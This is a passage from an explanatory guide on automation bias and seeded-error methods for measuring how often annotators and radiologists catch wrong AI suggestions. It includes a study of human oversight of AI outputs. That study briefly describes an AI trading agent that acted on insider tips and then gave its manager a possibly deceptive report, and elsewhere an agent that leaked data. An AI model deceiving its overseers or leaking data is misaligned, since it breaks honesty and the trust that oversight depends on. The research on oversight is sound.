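Annotators could learn from planted errors in the same way, particularly if the errors all follow one rule. If the organisers always suggest "Comment" for tweets about celebrities in protective suits, some annotators may decide that this is what "Comment" means and apply it to ordinary tweets. No exclusion list will catch those labels. Using several kinds of error, in several directions, makes a false rule harder to learn. Explaining the planted errors at the end also lets annotators correct what they have learned, though no experiment here has tested how well this works. The model's own systematic mistakes are probably the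 greater risk, because the invented company has 8,000 of them and nobody points them out.

Carry-over can also inflate the unaided rate. Annotators who have worked with suggestions all week may repeat the machine's mistakes even when they answer the test questions on empty forms. In the second experiment from 2023, the assisted group got 35% wrong with the AI and 18% wrong after it was turned off, a difference of 17 points. Comparing the 35% with the rate for people who had never seen the AI's advice gives an excess of 29 points. A project that uses empty forms as its baseline should therefore give at least some of them to annotators who haven't yet worked with the model.

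## Testing radiologists with incorrect AI advice on mammograms

A radiologist who accepts a wrong suggestion about a real patient might miss a cancer or order a needless biopsy. Researchers who plant wrong advice in medicine therefore use old cases, where nobody will act on the reader's answer. Old cases also come with a gold label, because the patient's later history is known. For example, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) used mammograms from 2010 to 2013 in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, and checked a cancer registry to see which women had been diagnosed within two years. However, readers of old cases know that no patient depends on them, and they often have less information. The readers in that study didn't have the women's biopsy history or reported symptoms, which the original radiologists had.

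Radiologists grade mammograms on a standard scale, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), whose main categories run from 1 (nothing to report) to 5 (almost certainly cancer). The category guides follow-up. Women in categories 1 and 2 return to routine screening, those in category 3 usually come back sooner for another image, and those in categories 4 and 5 usually need a biopsy.

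### The experiment with a simulated AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with suggestions from a fake AI system made to look like a real product. Screenshots in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), show the software loading an image, appearing to analyse it and displaying a heat map that the reader could switch off. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

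The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category. The years of experience come from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), and the months spent reading mammograms from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
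| Number of radiologists | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| Average experience | 2.8 years | 5.4 years | 15.2 years |
| Average time reading mammograms | 5 months | 13 months | 130 months |
| Right category, right suggestion | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Right category, wrong suggestion | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |

All three drops are statistically significant. The percentages in the last row exactly match 11 wrong suggestions per reader (24 of 121 answers, 30 of 121 and 25 of 55) but not 12, so one case may have been left out of the analysis. The figure for the very experienced group is imprecise because it comes from five people. Given how much their results varied, the true average for radiologists like them could be from about 34% to 57%.

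Dratsch and colleagues also calculated a "degree of bias", which is higher for readers who follow the suggestions more. When the AI suggested a category above the right one, the degree of bias averaged 4.0 for the inexperienced group, 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. The inexperienced group differed significantly from both others. The score can be used to rank the groups, but not as an acceptance rate, because it isn't a share of probes.

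The radiologists didn't simply copy the AI's suggestions. Copying every suggestion in the main set of 40 would have given 28 correct answers, or 70%. If the accuracies in the table hold for that set, the inexperienced radiologists scored about 62% and the very experienced about 71%. So the inexperienced group rejected enough good advice, and accepted enough bad advice, to do worse than if they had copied every suggestion.

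### Reading the result without an unaided group

The radiologists' accuracy was 79.7% with correct advice and 19.8% with incorrect advice. Correct advice probably helped them, so the 60-point gap combines what right suggestions added with what wrong suggestions took away. Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, which Dratsch and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation, so excess acceptance is impossible to calculate. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, nevertheless describes the readers' accuracy as having fallen from 79.7% to 19.8%.

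In a later study, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) asked ten radiology residents with 3 to 12 months of breast imaging to categorise 223 breasts without AI. The residents chose the same category as the experts 46.6% of the time, and were within one category 88.6% of the time. The images were different from those in the simulated-AI experiment, so these figures are only a rough guide to how its inexperienced radiologists would have done unaided. For illustration, suppose they would have scored 47% and, with no evidence at all, that the very experienced would have scored 70%.

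| | Inexperienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy (supposed) | 47% | 70% |
| Points gained from right suggestions | 33 | 12 |
| Points lost to wrong suggestions | 27 | 25 |
| Loss as a share of unaided right answers | 58% | 35% |

On these figures, the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by about the same number of points in both groups. The gap between right and wrong advice is wider for beginners (60 points, against 37 for the very experienced) mainly because beginners gain more from right advice. The very experienced still look more resistant if the loss is measured as a share of the answers they got right unaided. Different unaided rates would change these comparisons, so the experiment can't settle how much experience protects against wrong advice.

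The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder than the rest. Showing each image with a right suggestion to some readers and a wrong one to others would rule this out. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes the images in the two conditions as identical, but the abstract by Dratsch and colleagues says only that the AI suggested a wrong category for 12 of the 40 mammograms. Each reader went through the set once, so no reader saw the same image with both a right and a wrong suggestion.

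Some of the wrong answers may have been categories that the AI hadn't suggested, so the inexperienced group, with 80% of its answers wrong, accepted the AI's suggestion at most 80% of the time. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues misdescribe the same figures when they write that readers "incorrectly followed the AI information in 20 to 45% of the cases", because those are the shares of right answers. Between 55% and 80% of the answers were wrong, and an unknown share of these matched the suggestion.

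The ten correct suggestions at the start probably raised the readers' trust, and the 30% error rate afterwards should have lowered it, but we can't tell from the averages which had more influence. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the inexperienced radiologists gave the AI a median of 9 out of 10 for accuracy and themselves 2 out of 10 for skill, although the AI was right on only 38 of the 50 cases. This suggests that many of them hadn't noticed most of the errors. Comparing their responses to the first few wrong suggestions with their responses to the last few would show whether their trust declined.

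Sánchez objects that a 30% error rate is far above that of systems in clinical use. This is true across all mammograms, but less clearly true of cancers. The commercial program in the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues failed to flag 118 of 379 cancers (31%), some of which may not have been visible yet, and wrongly flagged 15 of 379 healthy women (4%). In a screening programme with five cancers per 1,000 women, a program like this would give radiologists wrong advice on about 4% of all cases but on nearly a third of cancers.

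Readers can follow bad AI advice too easily and still do better overall if most of the advice is good. Sánchez also describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with the usual reading.

### Studies where people also read without the AI

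In *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography* (2004), Alberdi and colleagues compared readers who saw a prompting program's marks with readers who judged the same mammograms without them, a comparison that the simulated-AI experiment lacked. They chose a set of mammograms that included many cancers the program had missed. Readers who saw the program's marks found fewer of those cancers than readers who did not.

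In two recent studies, the same people read images with and without AI. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), which Sánchez summarises, tracked the eye movements of ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service as they read 60 examinations. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans of 20 patients. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature that resembles an aneurysm, such as an artery that splits and rejoins.

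| Readers | Error | Without AI | With wrong AI advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening readers | Missing a cancer that the AI didn't flag | 29% | 61% | 32 points |
| Aneurysm readers, inexperienced | Suspecting an aneurysm where the AI wrongly marked one | 37% | 77% | 40 points |
| Aneurysm readers, moderately experienced | Same | 40% | 53% | 13 points |
| Aneurysm readers, very experienced | Same | 37% | 37% | 0 points |

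The last column is close to excess acceptance because the unaided readings used the same images. The aneurysm readers suspected something on well over a third of these harmless scans without help.

Both samples are small. The aneurysm study had nine readers in three groups of three, and each group gave 30 answers under each condition. The screening figures are medians for ten readers, on a test set that the researchers had deliberately filled with AI errors. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* calls the screening experiment a pilot study. A difference of 30 or 40 points is probably too large to be due to chance, but its exact size is unreliable.

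### How much experience protects

In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the very experienced group did better than the others on wrong suggestions, and the aneurysm study also suggests that experience helps. In the newest study, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues tested 20 radiology residents. Ten were in their first three years of training, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had finished a rotation in breast imaging.

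The residents read 15 fictitious cases without images. ChatGPT-4 Turbo had written the cases, each with a patient history and a description of the findings, and two breast radiologists had checked and edited them. Five cases were benign, five intermediate and five malignant. Below each case was an AI's estimate of the risk of cancer, with a short interpretation. Every case had one version with a fitting estimate and another with a wrong one, usually about 40 percentage points away. The researchers made two forms, so that a case with the right estimate on one form had the wrong estimate on the other, and randomly assigned each resident one form, so each resident saw each case once.

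The residents gave a BI-RADS category and chose what to do next, for example a biopsy or a return to annual screening.

| | Right estimate | Wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage residents, right category | 57% | 39% |
| Early-stage residents, right next step | 77% | 45% |
| Advanced residents, right category | 88% | 85% |
| Advanced residents, right next step | 91% | 89% |

The wrong estimates hardly affected the advanced residents. For the early-stage residents, the share of correct next steps fell by 32 percentage points, and on the malignant cases it fell from 92% to 48%. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds that an advanced resident followed a wrong estimate were about a tenth of those for an early-stage resident.

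But that figure probably also includes mistakes the early-stage residents would have made without the wrong estimate. They were weaker to begin with, and even when shown the right estimate they put only 44% of the malignant cases in the right category. There was again no unaided group for comparison.

Surprisingly, residents in their fourth or fifth year resisted the wrong advice, while radiologists with 15 years' experience had dropped to 45.5%. The difference between the tasks probably explains most of this. A written case describes the image, so a reader who knows the rules can check the AI's estimate against the text. A radiologist looking at a mammogram has to find and interpret the abnormality first, and a wrong suggestion can interfere with that. Scoring was also more lenient in the simulation, where any category in the right band counted as correct (1 or 2 for benign, 4 or 5 for malignant).

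Experience therefore seems to help most when people have what they need to check the suggestion, but it doesn't help reliably. The screening readers in the eye-tracking study read for a national programme and still missed twice as many of the cancers that the AI had overlooked. Experienced annotators should also take seeded-error tests, because they may still miss many errors even if they catch more of them.

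In the simulation, the residents trusted the wrong estimates less than the right ones (a median of 2 out of 5, against 4), so on the whole they noticed that something was wrong. But in 18 of the 93 cases where they chose the right category despite a wrong estimate, they still picked the next step that the AI's estimate implied. An organiser who recorded only the category would have missed these 18 cases.

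### Whether the direction of the error matters

Wrong suggestions can overstate or understate the chance of cancer, and the experiments don't agree on which misleads readers more. In the resident simulation, the early-stage residents lost 44 points on malignant cases with estimates that were too low and 28 on benign cases with estimates that were too high, but each percentage rests on only 25 answers and the difference could easily be chance. In the chest X-ray experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, the excess was about the same in both directions. Dratsch and colleagues found that inexperienced readers followed suggestions that were too high more than more experienced readers did, but that compares groups of readers and doesn't show that high suggestions are more persuasive than low ones.

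In the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, when wrong AI advice swayed radiologists, it was almost always towards judging a mammogram healthy. Three breast radiologists read 758 old mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. They worked in pairs and discussed any case that either reader had flagged. Six weeks later they read the mammograms again with a commercial AI. The wrong advice came from the AI's own mistakes, not from planted errors.

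| | Women with cancer recalled (of 379) | Healthy women recalled (of 379) |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, 2010–2013 | 232 (61%) | 6 (2%) |
| Study radiologists without AI | 307 (81%) | 124 (33%) |
| Study radiologists with AI | 284 (75%) | 53 (14%) |
| AI's flags alone | 261 (69%) | 15 (4%) |

The study radiologists recalled many more women than the original radiologists had. They may have sensed how common cancer was in the set, as the prevalence effect would predict, though they were also different people with less information. The AI used a threshold suited to ordinary screening and flagged far fewer women than they did. When they saw its results, they moved towards it, changing 168 individual readings from "abnormal" to "normal" and only 6 the other way. Of those 168 readings, 111 were of healthy women and 57 were of women with cancer.

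The same influence therefore spared 71 healthy women a recall but led the radiologists to miss a net 23 cancers, after counting the 16 they found only with the AI. Whether this is a good trade depends on how common cancer is among the women screened. The result also suggests why the experiments disagree about the direction of the AI's influence. These radiologists already flagged most of what the AI flagged, so its alarms could change few of their decisions, while its all-clears often contradicted them. Readers who are reluctant to flag cases might show the opposite pattern, which is another reason to plant both false alarms and false all-clears.

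The changes were also concentrated in the doubtful cases. The radiologists had rated each case on a scale similar to BI-RADS, and 161 of the 168 reversals were in cases they had rated 3. They hardly ever gave up a rating of 5. Faint signs, such as a distortion in the tissue, were easier to abandon than calcifications, which show up clearly. (The AI session always came second and nobody read the images twice without AI, so some of these changes may be ordinary second thoughts.)

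### Categories, explanations and written advice

Dratsch suggested after the experiment that showing the AI's confidence might help, for instance by displaying the probability of each output. The resident simulation displayed a percentage, and the early-stage residents followed it anyway. But that percentage was the estimated risk of cancer, not the program's confidence in that estimate, so the simulation didn't quite test the idea.

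In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave radiologists different amounts of information to explain an AI's suggestions on mammograms. In a second experiment, they first tried to give radiologists a positive, negative or mixed view of AI. The radiologists followed both right and wrong suggestions under all of these conditions, and neither the explanations nor the priming made much difference. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues cite the paper as finding that radiologists missed 16% of cancers because of wrong AI information. Readers would need to know the denominator to interpret that percentage as an acceptance rate, as with the 7% in the pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues.

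In the study by Cîrlig and colleagues, residents read mammograms without AI, then read them again four weeks later with their earlier answers and a commercial AI's output on the screen. They changed the category in only 216 of 2,230 readings (9.7%). Of these changes, 131 brought them closer to the experts and 80 took them further away. The 9.7% should not be compared with the results of Dratsch and colleagues, since most of the AI's output was presumably reasonable and gave the residents no cause to change anything. Still, the residents who had been least sure the first time changed their category in 23% of readings, compared with 4% for those who had been most sure. In another 325 readings, the residents kept the category but changed their confidence, usually upwards, and in 83% of those they said they did so because they trusted the AI over their first judgement.

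Doctors can ignore good written advice from a language model as well as follow bad advice. Sánchez describes a trial of 50 physicians, half of whom had access to GPT-4 while working through complex cases. Those with access scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference well within chance, although the model alone scored 92%. The researchers didn't find out why access helped so little. The physicians may have asked poor questions or dismissed answers that contradicted their first impression.

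Wrong written advice did harm in a trial in Pakistan that gave half of the doctors recommendations with deliberate errors. The other half got the recommendations unaltered, and no group worked without any. The difference between the halves may therefore overstate the harm, because good recommendations may have raised the other half's scores. The gap between right and wrong suggestions on mammograms has the same problem.

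It doesn't seem to matter much whether people believe the wrong advice comes from a machine. In a 2021 experiment that Sánchez cites, physicians got the same incorrect advice labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. This fits the mixed result from the Greek teachers, who followed the AI more than a colleague on only one kind of error.

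The doctors in Pakistan could also choose whether to look at the recommendations, and about 70% did. If the errors affected only those who looked, the effect on them was about 1.4 times (1 ÷ 0.7) the average difference between the two halves. An average loss of 10 points would then mean a loss of about 14 points among the doctors who read the bad advice. A trial where people have to ask for the advice will therefore tend to understate the effect of a pre-filled label.

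## Estimating how many real machine errors get through

The invented company wants to know how many of its model's 8,000 mistakes are still in the finished labels. Its annotators left the wrong label in place on 35% of the 5,000 seeded errors. If they missed the same share of the model's own mistakes, 2,800 of the 8,000 got through. This calculation uses the acceptance rate, not the excess acceptance.

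### The estimate from software testing

Harlan Mills of IBM proposed this reasoning in 1972 for computer programs with known faults planted in them. Farr (1983), in *A Survey of Software Reliability Modeling and Estimation*, gives the resulting estimate, which in words is

real errors in all = real errors found × seeded errors planted ÷ seeded errors found.

Dividing by the share of seeded errors found gives the same result. The formula works without knowing the total beforehand, which is useful because a real company wouldn't know that its model had made exactly 8,000 mistakes.

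Biologists count animals in the same way. A textbook chapter, *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), gives the example of a lake where a wildlife service tags 1,000 chub and releases them. If anglers later catch 50 tagged chub and 300 untagged ones, the lake holds about 6,000 untagged chub. The tagged chub can't be used to estimate the number of trout, because trout may be easier or harder to catch. Similarly, the machine's own errors may be easier or harder for annotators to catch than seeded ones, so the catch rate for seeded errors can't be used to estimate how many real errors get through.

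The estimate assumes that people catch seeded and real errors equally often. Farr calls this the biggest drawback of seeding and says that nobody can check it, especially late in a project. By then the testers have removed the easy faults and only subtle ones remain. An annotation project has the same difficulty if software filters out the model's obvious mistakes, such as impossible dates, before annotators see them.

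### Reweighting by type of error

Suppose the company's seeded errors were half slips, such as mistyped digits, and half violations of a labelling rule. Annotators caught 85% of the slips and 45% of the rule errors, which averages 65%. (The gap was even wider in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues.) But only a quarter of the model's own errors are slips. The other three quarters are rule errors, so the catch rate on real errors is

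0.25 × 85% + 0.75 × 45% = 55%.

Annotators therefore caught 4,400 of the 8,000 real errors, and 3,600 got through, which is 800 more than the first estimate.

The classical formula does worse than the first estimate, which had the wrong catch rate but the right total. The formula infers the total from the catch rate, so it gets both wrong. Dividing the 4,400 real corrections by 0.65 implies 6,769 errors in total, of which 2,369 are uncorrected.

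| Method | Real errors in all | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Known total, with the seeded catch rate of 65% | 8,000 | 2,800 |
| Classical formula, with the seeded catch rate of 65% | 6,769 | 2,369 |
| Either method, with the reweighted catch rate of 55% | 8,000 | 3,600 |

To reweight, the company needs to know the mix of its model's errors. It can estimate this by applying the classical formula to each type of error separately. The 1,700 corrected slips divided by 0.85 give 2,000, and the 2,700 corrected rule errors divided by 0.45 give 6,000. Someone has to sort the corrections, or at least a sample of them, by type. The company can't use the mix among the corrections directly, because slips are easier to catch and so are overrepresented, at 39% of the corrections (1,700 of 4,400).

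Because the catch rate is low, the second figure is sensitive to errors in it. If the true rate for rule errors were 40%, the same 2,700 corrections would imply 6,750 errors. Farr repeats a warning that the formula is noticeably biased unless testers find more than about 20 seeded errors on average. A company that estimates each type separately would need its annotators to find that many of each type. It also gets no estimate for a type of error that it never planted.

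Reweighting assumes that errors of the same type are equally hard to catch, but there is evidence against this from software. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* summarises an experiment with 17 Pascal programs that different people had written to do the same job. The researchers made 408 versions with one seeded error each and measured how long each version ran before it failed. Overall, seeded and real errors were about equally hard to find, which supports Mills's assumption. But errors of the same type varied in difficulty, and occasionally a seeded error corrected a real one.

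Seeded errors can also be harder to catch than real ones, which reverses the bias. In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) ran thousands of sets of 100 test cases on eight programs. One, from the European Space Agency, had 38 real faults, and the other seven had faults written by hand to be realistic. The researchers also altered all eight programs automatically, for example by swapping one operator for another or deleting a statement.

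On the space program, the average set of tests found 77% of the real faults and 75% of the automatic ones. On the other programs, the tests found 6 to 34 percentage points fewer of the handwritten faults than of the automatic ones. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the handwritten faults were harder to find than real ones. One cause is that the people who assembled the handwritten faults discarded 38% of the original set because too many tests detected them, but only 18% because they were too hard to detect. An annotation project could make the same mistake by dropping every seeded error that a pilot group caught easily. However, the evidence on real faults comes only from the space program, which was more than ten times as long as any of the others.

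### Removing the overcorrections

In the example, annotators corrected 4,400 labels that were really wrong, but the company's records don't separate these from overcorrections. If annotators also change 2% of the 92,000 right suggestions, that adds 1,840 changes, for a total of 6,240. Dividing this by the estimated catch rate of 0.65 gives 9,600 errors, with 3,360 left. This is close to the true 3,600 only because counting overcorrections raises the estimate nearly as much as the overstated catch rate lowers it. If annotators changed 5% of the right suggestions, the same calculation would give 4,846 errors left.

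The company can remove the overcorrections if it has also shown right suggestions on some gold items and measured the overcorrection rate *o*. Write *T* for the number of ordinary items, *C* for the number of changes and *c* for the catch rate on real errors. Then

real errors in all = (*C* − *o* × *T*) ÷ (*c* − *o*).

With *o* at 2% and *c* at 55%, this gives (6,240 − 2,000) ÷ 0.53 = 8,000, the right answer. The result is sensitive to *o* because right suggestions are far more common than wrong ones. If the company put *o* at 3% when it was really 2%, it would estimate about 6,200 errors instead of 8,000. Measuring a rate of 2% to within half a point takes about 3,000 independent judgements of right suggestions.

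Overcorrections also count as errors in the finished data. At an overcorrection rate of 2%, annotators introduced 1,840 errors on top of the 3,600 they missed, so the company's labels contain at least 5,440 errors. Annotators will also have replaced some of the model's wrong labels with other wrong ones.

### Checking against real errors

An annotation project can test Mills's assumption on real errors. The company gives a random sample of ordinary, unseeded items to people who haven't seen the suggestions. It uses their labels to find where the model was wrong, then looks up how often the original annotators had caught those errors. Software testers can't test the assumption by searching a program again for the same real faults, because they can't forget the faults they have already found.

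Suppose experts relabel 2,000 of the company's items. They should find about 160 model errors, of which annotators had caught about 88, or 55%. The 95% interval would run from 47% to 63%, barely enough to show that 65% is too high. A sample of this size would detect a true gap of 10 points about 70% of the time.

The sample also gives an estimate that doesn't use the seeded errors. The 72 errors that got through are 3.6% of 2,000 items, which implies 3,600 in the whole project, with a range of about 2,800 to 4,400. The seeded estimate of 2,800 has a much narrower range, roughly 2,700 to 2,900, but it is wrong. A sensible compromise is to combine the catch rate for each type from the seeded errors with the mix of types from the sample, and to check that the result falls within the sample's range.

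The relabelling has to be very accurate. If one person relabels the 2,000 items with a 5% error rate, they will disagree with about 92 of the 1,840 correct suggestions. Those 92 would look like model errors that the annotators missed, and the apparent catch rate would fall from 55% to about 35%. A second expert should therefore settle every disagreement without knowing which answer came from the model.

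Where two annotators already label each item, the company can also estimate the total number of errors without seeds or experts. Farr describes Rudner's proposal to have two teams test the same program separately. If the first finds *n* errors, the second finds *r*, and *k* of those errors are found by both, the total is about *n* × *r* ÷ *k*. A smaller overlap means that both teams have probably missed more errors. If two of the company's annotators each caught 85% of the slips and 45% of the rule errors, independently of each other, each would catch 4,400 errors, and 2,660 of these would be the same. The formula then gives 7,278 errors, which is again too low because both annotators tend to find the easy ones. Applying the formula to each error type separately fixes this in the example, but in practice two people who see the same persuasive suggestion will probably also miss the same errors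 within a type.

### What survey offices learned from real errors

The census verifiers in Lyberg's study removed 53% of the real errors in the easy variable but only 34% of those in the industry code. If the census office had planted wrong codes only in the easy variable and caught 53% of them, it would have estimated that 47% of the industry errors got through, but 66% did. The census sample had no planted codes, so we can't tell from it whether verifiers would have caught those as often as real errors of the same kind.

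Beck and colleagues explain why people accept wrong suggestions with a 2012 framework that Lyberg and others developed for verifiers of survey codes. It has four principles: people try to save mental effort, use shortcuts, are swayed by whether they like or trust the source, and expect a system to be logical. A verifier who expects a logical system may be readier to accept a code from a neighbouring category than a random one, because the neighbouring code looks like the result of a rule. If so, random changes to gold labels would be easier to catch than a model's own errors. Beck and colleagues didn't test this last principle, because their experiment couldn't show what annotators expected of the system.

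### Raters checking an AI's own errors

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 3,957 questions with known answers that current models often get wrong, rather than planting errors. On these questions, 416 people recruited through Prolific gave 35,613 judgements. The questions resemble the work of overseeing an AI. For example, raters decided whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, and which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Other questions tested factual or cultural knowledge.

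Three people answered each question without help, and three others answered it with each of two kinds of assistance:

- With the first, called Top-N, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three possible answers with a short reason for each. The answers appeared in random order, and raters couldn't see which one the model favoured.
- With the second, called iterative subtask delegation, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones. It filled in the answers it was confident about, which raters could edit, and left the rest to them.

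For each question, Shi and colleagues took the most common answer among the three raters. They also had each model answer the questions by itself, and sorted the questions by whether the model was right. The table shows how often the raters' most common answer was right in each group. The figures for questions the model got right are calculated from the other shares the researchers report.

| Questions | Raters alone | Raters with assistance |
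|---|---|---|
| **Top-N, from Sonnet** | | |
| Sonnet wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Sonnet right | 76% | 84% |
| All | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| **Subtasks, from Gemini** | | |
| Gemini wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Gemini right | 78% | 89% |
| All | 62.5% | 64.5% |

Sonnet was wrong on about 1,370 questions. Raters working alone got roughly 500 of these right, and raters with its help got roughly 280. With Gemini's help, overall accuracy rose by two points even though raters corrected far fewer of its errors, so anyone looking only at overall accuracy would have concluded that the assistance was working. Individual raters' accuracy on the model's errors also fell, by 12.6 points with Top-N and 10.8 points with subtasks, when the eight datasets were weighted equally.

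Much of the assistance amounted to pre-annotation. On the cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, so most raters only reviewed its answers. Showing raters alternative answers didn't help much. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another listed answer was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% of the time on the chatbot replies.

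In one deception question, an AI trading agent bought shares after insider tips and then told its manager that it had considered the tips. The reference answer is that the report is not deceptive, and all three raters working alone agreed. Sonnet labeled it deceptive, and so did the three raters who saw Sonnet's arguments for both answers, although they were less confident than the raters who worked alone.

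The fall in corrections is probably a real effect of the assistance, but its size is uncertain. The researchers ran each condition as a separate study and can't show that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed. Weaker raters in the assisted groups wouldn't explain the whole pattern, because those groups did better than the others on questions that the model got right. Each kind of assistance also came from only one model, so differences between the kinds could be due to either the method or the model.

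More importantly for a comparison with seeded errors, "Sonnet wrong" refers to the answer the model gave by itself, which may differ from what raters saw. On the factual and cultural questions, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when assisting. Some assisted raters therefore saw wrong advice on questions listed as "right" in the table, so 20.6% is not exactly the catch rate for displayed errors.

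Shi and colleagues also found two mistakes in their own data that would have distorted the comparison. On one set of factual questions, the unaided group at first had about seven answers per question and the assisted groups about three. A vote among seven people is right more often than a vote among three, so assistance looked worse than it was. On the cultural questions, the software that read the raters' answers had dropped a quarter of the unaided answers because of their format but hardly any of the answers given with subtasks, which made the subtasks look better than they were. A company that compares annotators with a relabelled sample should use the same number of labels per item and count the discarded answers in each group.

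Reweighting by type doesn't correct for differences in item difficulty, which also affect seeding. In the table, raters working alone were right on 76% of the questions that Sonnet got right, but on only 37% of those it got wrong. A model's errors therefore tend to fall on items that people also find hard. If a company plants errors on randomly chosen gold items, most will land on easier ones, and annotators will probably catch a larger share of them than of real errors. Choosing gold items on which the model's confidence is low, or on which unaided annotators often disagree, would bring the difficulty of the planted errors closer to that of real ones. The gap may be smaller in an ordinary project, because the researchers chose questions on which models do badly, and the questions differed greatly between datasets.

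### Choosing between real and seeded errors

The invented company could copy this design using its existing model and gold items. The model is wrong on 8% of items, so it should be wrong on about 400 of the 5,000 gold items. Showing annotators the model's own suggestions on all of them would give the company about 400 real errors with known answers. Annotators would still see an error rate of 8%, and the company wouldn't have to deceive them about any suggestion. With one judgement of each error, it could estimate the catch rate to within about 5 percentage points.

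This design gives a better estimate of how many errors get through if two conditions hold. The gold items must be a fair sample of the ordinary ones, which they aren't if the organisers kept only items that everybody agreed on, and the model must not have learned from the gold items. If the company also wants to know how many of those errors the suggestions caused, it still needs a group of annotators who work without suggestions.

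The reference answers also have to be reliable, because real errors are often disputable. Shi and colleagues read a transcript where raters seemed to have relied too much on a model that called an AI agent's behaviour suspicious. They found that the agent had leaked data, and that the reference answer seemed to record only whether its plan had succeeded. For the chatbot replies, the raters didn't see the earlier conversation that the original user had seen, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable choices. With seeded errors, the organisers can have experts check each one beforehand.

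Seeding is more practical when real errors are scarce. If the model were wrong on only 1% of items, the 5,000 gold items would contain about 50 errors, too few to estimate separate rates for slips and rule errors. Seeding also lets the organisers show the same item with a right suggestion to some annotators and a wrong one to others, which they can't do if they show only the model's own suggestions.

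A company that monitors its annotators continuously could use both real and seeded errors. It would measure the catch rate on real errors once, and if annotators caught 55% of those and 65% of the seeded ones, it would lower its later seeded results accordingly. It would have to repeat the comparison whenever it changed the model.
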